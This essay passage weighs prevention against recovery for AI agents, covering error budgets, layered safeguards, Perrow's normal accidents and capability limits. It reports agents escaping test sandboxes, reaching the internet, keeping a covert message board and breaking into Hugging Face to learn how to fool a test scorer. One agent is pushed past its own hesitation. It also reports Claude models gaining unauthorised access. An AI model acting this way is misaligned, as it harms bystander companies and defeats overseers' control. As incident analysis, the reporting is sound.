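Better models have not made surprises rare enough to ignore, which supports the case for resilience. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four that needed the same skill, and each model answered every question six times. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers used the same answers to calculate how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, or 16 correct answers in total. The top five averaged 85.8% on this measure.

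The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Its single-try score was 97.8%, which would have given it only about a 70% chance of 16 correct answers if its errors had been spread at random. It did better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. With four tries at each question, it was right at least once on 97.9%, barely more than with one try. A company that asks the same model to check its own answer would therefore catch very few errors. A different model may not help either. In one group of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, although they rarely failed the other three.

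People are also poor at guessing where models will fail. Across 19 types of question, models tended to do worse on the types people found easier. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects in pictures was among the easiest types for people but among the hardest for the models. A manager who starts an agent on the jobs that look simplest may therefore pick ones it does badly.

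The results show that a company cannot tell from a high average score which of its own cases will fail. They do not give a failure rate for the database agent, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, they tested no agents with tools, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

Developers also try to prevent bad behaviour through alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as people intend. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that this training often generalises poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape its Claude models' character have often changed their behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports similar early results, in which a model scored much the same on realistic chat and agent tests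 whether its extra training used aligned or misaligned documents. Training on cases that resemble a test can also be misleading, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, because the bad behaviour disappears from the test without becoming rarer in separate audits.

Some evidence favours control. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude found training methods that improved benchmark scores for all ten kinds of alignment failure it worked on, without making the models less capable. Training can evidently fix a fault that somebody has defined and measured. But Claude was trying to raise those scores, so the result is weaker evidence about faults that nobody has thought to measure.

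A surprise can also be partly foreseen. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models being tested without their usual cybersecurity safeguards had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in reports on earlier models. It knew about the tendencies but not when they would lead to an incident, which supports preparing for surprises. However, the models had reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment, the kind of fault that better control could have prevented.

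### Error budgets, failure tests and blameless reviews

Software companies routinely plan for failure. One way they do this is with an error budget, a practice Google's engineers made popular. A team decides how reliable a service needs to be, and the permitted shortfall becomes its budget. For example, a target of 99.9% availability allows 43.2 minutes of outage every 30 days. While some of the budget remains, the team can release new features and take risks. Once it has used up the budget, it stops releasing features and works on reliability until the service is back within its target. Developers and operators therefore agree in advance when to stop releases, instead of arguing about it after every outage.

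The company has to choose carefully what it counts. In the half-hour in which the agent deleted 1,800 accounts, the database never went down, so the incident would have used none of the 43.2 minutes. A budget for wrong merges would be more useful. If the agent makes 10,000 merges a night and the company wants 99.9% of them to be correct, it is accepting ten wrong merges a night, or 300 in 30 days. The 1,800 deletions would use up six months' allowance at once, and the agent would return to proposing merges for a clerk to approve. A budget like this suits errors that are small, similar and easy to repair, so the company should not have one for deleting the only backup.

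Teams can cause failures deliberately to find weaknesses before an accident exposes them. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program switches off the company's own servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Before a careful test, the team predicts the result, such as "we will notice within five minutes and lose nothing", limits how much the test can affect, and agrees when to abandon it. Afterwards, the team compares the prediction with what happened. The database team could create 50 dummy accounts, delete them without warning the technician on duty, and time how long it takes someone to notice and restore them. On another day, it could switch the agent off and see whether the clerks can still do the work. Woods reports that organisations running critical digital services accept small failures even at busy times, because events at the edge of what a system can handle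 show which skills and tools people need.

After a test or an incident, the company holds a blameless review, in which the people involved reconstruct what each of them knew at the time and why their actions made sense to them. The company agrees not to punish honest mistakes, because staff who fear punishment leave out details that others need. Staff are still accountable for the repairs, each of which has an owner and a deadline. A good review of the bad merges would uncover the clerks' habit of checking first names, which a search for the guilty technician would probably miss.

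Agents complicate these reviews. Reviewers may be tempted to conclude that "the agent did it" without holding anyone responsible or learning who set the permissions and why the alert took ten minutes. They may also ask the agent to explain itself, and its explanation may be incomplete. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A log of the agent's actions is safer evidence than its explanation.

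### How financial regulators do it

UK financial regulators have made a version of this compulsory. Their operational resilience rules, which took effect in March 2022, require banks, insurers and other large financial firms to assume that disruption will happen. Each firm identifies its important business services, meaning those whose failure could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the financial system. For each service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption it can accept. The tolerance must include a time limit and can include other measures. The firm then maps the people, technology and suppliers the service depends on, and tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. Firms had until March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances.

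An impact tolerance applies to a single disruption, whereas an error budget adds up many small ones over a month. The tolerance also doesn't depend on the cause, so the company need not estimate how likely its agent is to invent a rule about surnames. It only has to ask how long customers could manage without their accounts. In the earlier timeline, the accounts were back by noon, ten hours after the merges began at two in the morning. That would be within a tolerance of one day but not one of four hours. To meet the shorter limit, the company would have to restore accounts faster or find another way to serve customers in the meantime.

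The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which focuses on computer systems, has applied to most financial firms since January 2025. Firms must test those systems regularly, and regulators can require the more important firms to undergo realistic simulated attacks at least every three years. A firm that restores backup data on its own systems must use equipment that is physically and logically separate from the original system. After a major incident disrupts its core activities, the firm must review the causes and the response. Its management body is ultimately responsible for all this. Firms must also plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports a critical service.

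DORA also has long requirements on protection and prevention, so its lawmakers did not intend recovery to replace control. Neither set of rules was written for AI agents, but both apply when a firm uses an agent to run an important service. The British approach has an advantage for agents because a firm can set a tolerance even if it can't predict how the agent will fail. Its weakness is that time is a poor measure of some harms. For example, a bank could restore its service within an hour but have already sent customers' private data to strangers.

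### The emperor's clothes

The safety consultant Dominic Cooper doubts that any of this theory makes people safer. In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2020) argues that no peer-reviewed evidence shows whether the central claims of Safety-II, resilience engineering and two related movements are true. He finds that these movements have few practical methods of their own, and says their supporters rely on traditional safety tools to solve actual problems. This makes the ideas hard to test, because if injuries fell, nobody could tell whether the new ideas or the old tools were the cause.

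Cooper also criticises the emphasis on success. In 2019, 5,333 of about 125 million American workers died from injuries at work. Even a 99.9% survival rate would have meant 125,000 deaths that year. An error budget that is sensible for minutes of outage can therefore be appallingly high for deaths.

Defenders of the school can reply that Cooper asks for the wrong kind of evidence. Hollnagel and colleagues had argued five years earlier that counting accidents is a poor way to measure safety, because a safer organisation has fewer accidents to count, which makes improvement harder to show. Woods bases his theory on case studies from intensive care, emergency departments, warfare and digital services. In some, people built up the capacity to adapt as their system grew more brittle. In others, that capacity ran out before a failure.

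This reply is only partly convincing. Case studies can show how people cope, but researchers usually know the outcome before they begin, so they can easily find resilience in the survivors and brittleness in the rest. Cooper's own comparison is no better. He describes fishing skippers who keep working in increasingly dangerous conditions as resilience engineering in pure form, and points out that fatal incidents halve when the industry adopts formal safety structures. But a skipper with no reserves, no help nearby and no willingness to stop is closer to Woods's description of a brittle system.

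Cooper calls his paper a position paper, but his request for field experiments is reasonable, and the working practices are easier to test than the theory. A company can measure how long it takes to restore 50 dummy accounts before and after six months of rehearsals. The rehearsals are working only if that time falls, and even then the company has to check that managers have not responded by giving the agent more dangerous work.

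### A company built to recover

A company that accepted this view would still restrict its agent, but would spend less time perfecting the restrictions before launch and more on what happens afterwards. It might let the agent merge records in one region, with a cap on wrong merges, and expand to other regions only after the team had restored the first region's data in a rehearsal. Senior managers would decide how long customers can go without their accounts, and the people on shift would decide how to stay within that limit.

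The technician could pause every agent without asking anyone, and could call a colleague early without having to justify a false alarm. The database team and the call centre would agree in advance to lend each other staff. Clerks would merge records by hand one day a month so they did not forget how. Reviews would cover incidents, failure tests and a few ordinary nights, and clerks and engineers would both attend.

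These preparations cost money even in months when nothing goes wrong. If five clerks each spend one day a month on work the agent could do, the company pays for 60 days a year that look like waste on a spreadsheet. Resilience engineers would expect a manager looking for savings to target those days quickly. The company therefore needs someone senior enough to refuse the cut, and that person will have to justify the spending without being able to say which incident it is for.

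## Two further positions: combine both, or delegate less

Many people who write about AI agents recommend that companies both restrict their agents and rehearse recovery, because the two measures address different stages of the same accident. Others argue that some work is too dangerous to give to an agent, however good the restrictions and rehearsals are.

### Prevention and recovery controls

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort safeguards by when they act. Risk factors are conditions that make a failure more likely, such as several agents sharing one underlying model. Prevention controls remove a risk factor or stop it from causing a failure. Recovery controls detect a failure that has begun and limit its consequences. Both need foundational controls, such as logs and a reliable record of each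 agent's identity. Assurance activities test whether the other controls work.

For the customer database, the risk factor is a vague instruction about duplicates. One prevention control is a form that requires the agent to enter a first name, surname, postcode and date of birth before it can propose a merge. The alert on deletions and the ability to return to last night's records are recovery controls. Deleting dummy accounts to see who notices is an assurance activity. A manager who sorts the company's safeguards this way may find that it has five ways to prevent a bad merge but no way to reverse one. Reid and colleagues do not want every system to have every control, and they accept that an organisation may choose fewer controls and more failures if the possible harm is minor.

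Researchers have neglected recovery. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 papers related to the security of AI agents with wide access to tools and data. Eleven of the 12 defences it compares restrict how an agent uses its tools, but only two partly address recovery. None of the ten benchmarks it examines measures how quickly an organisation can recover from an attack or withdraw an agent's permissions. The case for combining prevention and recovery therefore rests more on reasoning than on evidence that recovery from agents' mistakes works well.

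Chen and colleagues argue that organisations should specify recovery when they deploy an agent, because it is too late to improvise after an incident. Many ways of recovering have to be set up beforehand. If the merging agent logs in with a clerk's account, the company can't cancel the agent's access without locking out the clerk, and the log won't show which of them deleted a record. The agent may also keep notes between sessions. Without dated copies of those notes, the company could restart the agent with the rule about surnames and postcodes still in place. None of the 12 defences protects this kind of memory.

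### The arithmetic of layers

Several imperfect safeguards can be very effective together, provided they fail on different occasions. For example, the agent might attempt 10,000 harmful changes, which a gatekeeper program, a second AI model and a clerk check in turn. Each of them misses 10% of the changes it checks. If their misses are independent, 1,000 changes get past the gatekeeper, 100 of those get past the second model, and ten get past the clerk, so the combined miss rate is 0.1%.

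If all three rely on the same mistaken rule about duplicates, they miss the same 1,000 changes, and the second and third checks add nothing. Most real safeguards fall between these extremes, but even a small overlap greatly increases the number of changes that get past all three. Suppose each safeguard still misses 1,000 of the 10,000 changes, but 200 of those are the same for all three. Each misses its other 800 independently, from among the remaining 9,800 changes. About five of those 9,800 get past all three, and adding the shared 200 brings the total to about 205.

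| What the three safeguards share | Harmful changes that pass all three, out of 10,000 | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| No weakness | 10 | 0.1% |
| A blind spot covering 2% of harmful changes | About 205 | About 2% |
| Every weakness | 1,000 | 10% |

A fourth safeguard with the same blind spot would catch fewer than five more. The company would do better to look for a check that works differently.

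It can also test whether safeguards miss the same errors. If the database team plants 1,000 bad merges among dummy accounts, three independent safeguards should let about one through. If 20 get through, the safeguards share a weakness, even though each looks acceptable when tested alone. The test covers only the kinds of bad merge the team can think of, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

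### What independence requires

Buying a second AI model does not guarantee an independent check. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, who found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, random errors would match only a third of the time. Models also tend to change their answers to match an apparent consensus, so Reid and colleagues suggest hiding each agent's first answer from the others. They advise organisations to find out which of their agents share a base model, training data or prompt style. A gatekeeper written in ordinary code is likely to fail in different ways from a language model, unless its programmer copied the agent's rule. It should also have its own login and its own source of information, because a wrong date of birth in the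 customer table will affect every check that uses it.

People need similar separation. A clerk who sees "approved by two systems" beside a proposed merge has a reason to agree before looking at the records. Two clerks trained from the same manual will probably both be unaware of whatever it leaves out, and two who report to the same sales manager will feel the same pressure to clear the queue. Reid and colleagues recommend adopting the old rule that nobody may both start and approve an important action. Even with this separation, a clerk who knows that two checks come first may pay less attention, so adding a safeguard can make an existing one miss a larger share of errors.

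Suppliers are harder to separate because the company often can't see what they share. Jenkins and colleagues describe agents whose model, plug-ins and data services come from different parties, any of whom may hold the logs that a supervisor needs. Two monitoring products with different brand names could run on the same model in the same data centre, so one outage would disable both. The company should ask suppliers which models and data centres they use, require notice of changes, and keep its own copy of the logs. All this costs money, and a small company may be able to afford only one independent check, but that would be a better purchase than three similar ones.

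### Perrow and normal accidents

Safeguards are also parts of a system, and they can fail in combination with the parts they protect. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory about such combinations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. In *Accidents, Normal*, a summary of the theory, he attributes the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them. Together, the failures produced signals that were correct but misleading, and the operators followed their training, which made things worse. More than half of the reactor's core melted, and Perrow thinks all of it could have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

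Perrow believed that some systems will eventually have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't easily understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning each step follows the last with so little delay or slack that failures spread before people can stop them. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent lecturer or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from the design, although they may be very rare.

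If such an accident could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate a large area, Perrow wanted society to redesign the system, make it much smaller or abandon it. A customer database is far less dangerous, but the same remedies apply on a smaller scale. Thirty merging agents, a repair agent and an invoicing agent, all working on the same records, can affect each other in ways no one expects. The company could simplify the system by retiring the repair agent, or loosen it by holding every deletion for 24 hours. The delay would give people time to find the merging agents' mistakes before customers lost their accounts, though it would not make the agents more accurate.

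Perrow also identified a dilemma in how organisations assign authority. Tightly coupled systems need central decisions, because the response must be immediate and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But systems with complex interactions need decentralised decisions, because only the people near the equipment can make sense of small, strange failures. In the company, the technician may be the only person who understands the odd merges, while the operations director may be the only one who knows that pausing the agent will also stop the invoices. Perrow saw no clear solution apart from extensive redesign, which would make the system less efficient. The 24-hour hold is a modest version of that solution, because it gives the technician time to ring the director.

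### High reliability and nuclear weapons

The high-reliability researchers whom Leveson criticises thought organisations could do better than Perrow's theory implied. Those at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, all with very few serious accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the conditions that supporters of this view consider important, including leaders who put safety first, redundancy, constant training, learning from near misses, and authority for the people closest to a problem. A strong shared culture offers a partial answer to Perrow's dilemma, because leaders can let front-line staff act alone if everyone has learned the same priorities. On this view, the company could keep its complicated arrangement of agents if it ran them with enough discipline.

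The counterexamples are less damaging to Perrow's argument than they first appear. He agreed that air traffic control had become safer, but he attributed this partly to separation rules and narrower routes that had loosened its coupling, which is the sort of redesign he recommended.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the US nuclear arsenal, which seemed to have an excellent safety record. His book *The Limits of Safety* draws on formerly classified archives, which Princeton University Press says revealed a history of close calls. In *Limits of safety*, a short summary of the research, Sagan argues that adding backup safety devices to a complex organisation often creates hidden common-cause failures, and that people's own interests limit how much they learn from accidents.

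One of his cases is a US bomber that crashed near Thule in Greenland in 1968 with nuclear weapons on board. The bomber was watching an early-warning radar station so that commanders could tell an attack on the station from a broken communications link. This backup could itself have caused a false alarm. If the bomber had crashed at the station and a weapon had exploded, commanders could have lost contact with both at once and concluded that an attack had begun.

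Sagan found that normal accident theory explained such incidents better, but his evidence could not settle the dispute. None of the close calls led to nuclear war. Supporters of high reliability theory can credit training and backups for this, while Sagan's supporters can credit luck and individual common sense.

Decades without a catastrophe are weak evidence, as a month without incidents was for the agent. An organisation with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year would still have a 74% chance of getting through 30 years without one. Perrow cites a US government estimate that 17 chemical releases in 20 years could have been as catastrophic as the one at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands. The other necessary conditions, such as the wrong wind direction or a large population nearby, were missing. Anyone who looked only at deaths could have wrongly concluded that the risk was well managed.

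The definitions also cause problems. Perrow reserves the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tried hard to be safe. In a later essay, *Normal Accidents* in The Montreal Review, he says that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima qualifies, so two of the worst nuclear accidents do not confirm his theory. Under the rival theory, an organisation that has a disaster no longer looks like a high-reliability organisation, so the most awkward cases do not count against that theory.

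The company can't settle the question by waiting to see whether its agents cause an accident, but it can measure the two properties that worried Perrow. It could count how many other systems use the merging agent's output and how many minutes pass before a deletion becomes final. If the first number is rising and the second is falling, the arrangement is becoming more dangerous, even if nothing has gone wrong.

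### The argument against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sets out five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a model produces text that has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, it chooses between paths in the program. At the third, it picks tools and decides how to use them. At the fourth, it controls which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest, it writes and runs new code.

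Mitchell and colleagues compared the benefits and risks of greater autonomy for 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. They found that the risks to people grew as users gave up more control. Up to the fourth level of autonomy, developers control which code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create security problems that the developers did not foresee. The researchers found that some benefits also grow with autonomy, but saw no clear benefit in full autonomy. They recommend semi-autonomous systems, which leave people with some control.

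Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before staff discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This is good evidence for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, and equally good evidence for independent safeguards, because the staff needed a second source of information.

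Mitchell and colleagues reason about types of system and do not measure how often accidents happen at each level of autonomy. Their boundary is also hard to apply. Coding agents now routinely write and run new code, which would put them at the highest level. But Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy as running such code "beyond predefined constraints", and a coding agent confined to a test environment does not do that. Under the narrower definition, their proposal amounts to constraints that most advocates of control already want, while the wider one would rule out products that many software companies use every day.

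A more modest way to delegate less is to ask whether a task needs an agent. Reid and colleagues suggest considering a workflow, in which people fix the order of the steps and a model carries out some of them. For example, an ordinary program could search the database for possible duplicates, a model could judge whether "Jon Smyth" and "John Smith" are likely to be the same person, and the program could send the result to a clerk. The model would have no access to the database. Reid and colleagues found in their discussions with Australian industry that businesses were already limiting customer-facing agents to narrow tasks.

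Delegating less has an advantage over adding layers of checking because it reduces the number of harmful actions the agent can attempt. Layers reduce the share of those actions that get through, and they do it badly if they have a common weakness. An agent without permission to delete accounts cannot delete them by mistake, even on a night when the gatekeeper, the second model and the clerk would all have missed the problem.

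### Limits on capability

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to discuss a related idea, an industry-wide limit on how capable models become until developers can show that they have adequate safeguards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for shared limits in November (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models' behaviour.

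Pachocki proposed perplexity as one measure for setting the limits. It shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. A perplexity of eight means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought it was a good candidate for one measure of progress.

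Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the proposal on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than give up human control. They wanted the limits to loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since Constantin also reports OpenAI's statement that it suspended work on its strongest models in September, at a commercial cost, when an agent escaped from a test environment. But this was a single voluntary pause, and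 it did not bind OpenAI's competitors.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that restraint was needed and wrote that AI must not go on improving itself without human oversight. He called perplexity an excellent research tool but thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a limit based on perplexity alone could miss improvements made at that stage. A cap on merges per hour would have a similar weakness if the agent could change the same records through a bulk update.

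The company can borrow the principle and choose measures that it can check. For instance, it might let the agent merge records without a clerk only after tests in which fewer than one in 1,000 planted errors get past all the safeguards and the database team restores a region's records within four hours. The agent would lose this permission if a later test failed. Somebody who does not benefit from the faster merging should judge the results, a role that OpenAI's proposal does not assign to anyone.

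### What unused autonomy costs

If an agent proposes 10,000 merges of duplicate customer records a night and a clerk spends two minutes approving each, the company needs 333 hours of clerks' time every day, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. The company will not hire that many, so either the clerks will approve merges without reading them, or most of the duplicates will stay in the database and customers will keep getting two copies of every letter. The company could let the agent act alone where mistakes are easy to undo, but that gives the agent some of the autonomy that a cautious manager wanted to withhold.

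In other settings, waiting has more serious consequences than unwanted post. Reid and colleagues mention a trial in which the Australian telecoms company Telstra used agents to detect network outages and move critical services to working equipment. If those agents had to wait for an engineer's approval, customers could be without a connection for longer. Mitchell and colleagues accept that robots could save lives by defusing bombs or clearing poisons. OpenAI points to scientific discovery, new treatments and defence against cyberattacks as reasons to keep building more capable AI. People make mistakes too, so taking work away from an agent is not automatically safer.

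These costs are real, but the people who save money by delegating are often not the ones who suffer when it goes wrong. Perrow wanted organisations to pay for the accidents they caused, so that taking risks would be expensive for them. He also thought it more reasonable for a dangerous system's operators to bear its risks than for users or bystanders, and least reasonable for future generations. By that standard, the company has a better case for letting an agent reorganise internal files than for letting it delete customers' accounts, even if both would save the same amount of money.

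## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, was a bystander in Perrow's sense when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents left the environment OpenAI had built to isolate them, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI did not connect its test with the break-in until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.

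An experimental model that OpenAI used only for internal research drove most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers, also took part. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI found in its technical report of 26 August that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, according to outside investigators at METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, cited in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Both companies had at first thought the agents wanted to steal the answers, but the investigators said the agents already had a way to produce answers without doing the tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging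 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the effort was wasted because the company's own version of the scorer did not check how an agent had reached its answer.

### The warnings before the break-in

In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal service meant to supply them with software. By 26 May, some had also found a way to reach the internet when their tasks did not allow it. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the service as a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.

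On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the service as a message board and to move through the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Agents had gained administrator rights over the service the day before, but responders seem to have discovered this only in July.

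Of the five steps of a response, OpenAI managed detection but failed at the next one, deciding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company published essentially none of its employees' reasoning, so outsiders can only guess why the test went on. Staff may have thought strange network activity was normal in a hacking test, doubted that they had the authority to stop the test, or not wanted to lose the results. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, and a better alarm would not help with any of them.

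Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the service made it unavailable. Responders investigated the next day and found an administrator account that no employee had created. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July with the known weakness closed. OpenAI reported the weakness to the software's supplier and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

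At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route. By that afternoon they had a new message board.

The July response restored the service quickly and competently but did not deal with the agents that had broken it. OpenAI says the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although one team had seen it in May and other responders had seen it eight days earlier. Gruetzemacher warns against a similar mistake, lifting containment too soon.

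### Two investigations of one break-in

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet and shared them on the message board. The agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server early the next morning, and by that afternoon they were running their own code there. METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that joined the attack.

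Some agents refused to take part, while others had doubts but carried on. OpenAI describes one that paused after recognising that it should not attack a real company's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although no one at either company had given permission.

Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous system was responsible but not whose it was. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported at the time that the company had not publicly attributed the attack or identified the model behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

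OpenAI's alert on 19 July was for a different problem, unusual activity on its own research systems, which agents were also attacking. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because its attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they recognised that it was the same incident only when they shared what they had found. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

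The shutdowns took longer. OpenAI began stopping the active tests on 19 July and blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the experimental model's family and locked away the weights, the files that contain the models. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which it had missed because hardly anyone used it. OpenAI also paused part of the training of its newest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

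These dates give the following delays. Where OpenAI has published exact times, the calculations use them.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A team sees the message board and forbidden internet access, about 26 May | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face, 11 July | About 46 days |
| On-call staff let the test continue, 27 June | OpenAI takes the compromised service offline, 5 July | 8 days |
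| On-call staff let the test continue, 27 June | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face, 11 July | 14 days |
| Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face, 11 July | The agents' last recorded action, 13 July | 2 days 10 hours |
| Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | 4 days |
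| OpenAI's alert, 19 July | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | OpenAI stops all use of the main model, 25 July | 5 days |

Even during the shortest of these delays, the five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. They also took full control of a machine in the research network. Three minutes before responders began stopping the tests, an agent solved one of the challenges it was supposed to be working on.

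The alert of 27 June came on a Saturday, and those of 5 and 19 July came on Sundays. The agents also entered Hugging Face on a weekend. A company that relies on stop authority has to give weekend staff as much of it as weekday staff.

### How Hugging Face recovered

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real threats from routine noise in its security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this with revealing the intrusion. The detection was not fast, however. Several security tools had picked up signals, but nobody raised their priority or connected them in time, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* by the IT company noze. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

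The staff then had to find out what the agents had done, because they needed to know which stolen credentials to replace. The log held more than 17,000 events. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces the company's explanation that the work was hard because the few successful actions were hidden among thousands of failures. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions according to noze's figures, an average of about five a minute.

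Hugging Face gave the log to its own AI agents, which rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from false trails. The company says this took hours instead of days. The analysis also identified many more of the stolen secrets than a simple search of the logs, which by noze's account found only a quarter of them. Investigators found the rest by decoding the attacking agents' hidden messages.

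Hugging Face first tried to do this work with leading commercial models hosted by their developers, whose safeguards blocked the requests and nearly stalled the work. The requests had to include real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

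The refusals show one organisation's control weakening another's resilience. The safeguards did what their developers intended, which was to keep models from helping attackers. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against them. But a recovery plan that depends on a supplier's model also depends on the supplier's rules, which were probably not written with an emergency in mind.

The company closed the routes the agents had used, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. Rob Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because staff could not distinguish malicious software from harmless code left over from the test. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee helped to write, lists replacing credentials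 in bulk, rebuilding from clean copies and using AI to reconstruct events as the measures that worked. Rebuilding lets staff replace a machine without first working out everything an intruder did to it.

### What the agents reached

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, had full control of at least one machine, and obtained credentials for databases, code and the company's internal messaging. They downloaded four private collections of source code. They also proposed a change to some private code, but it never reached the live service.

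The effect on customers was much smaller. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which appeared to hold material for ExploitGym and a related test. The only customer records they read were technical details of search queries. Hugging Face found no effect on any other models, datasets or software packages that its customers use. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or products.

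Some of the harm extended beyond Hugging Face's own systems. One agent copied part of a private dataset into a public one, and rebuilding servers cannot undo that disclosure for anyone who had already read the data. OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents used four accounts on four other services during the incident, two of them only to read information.

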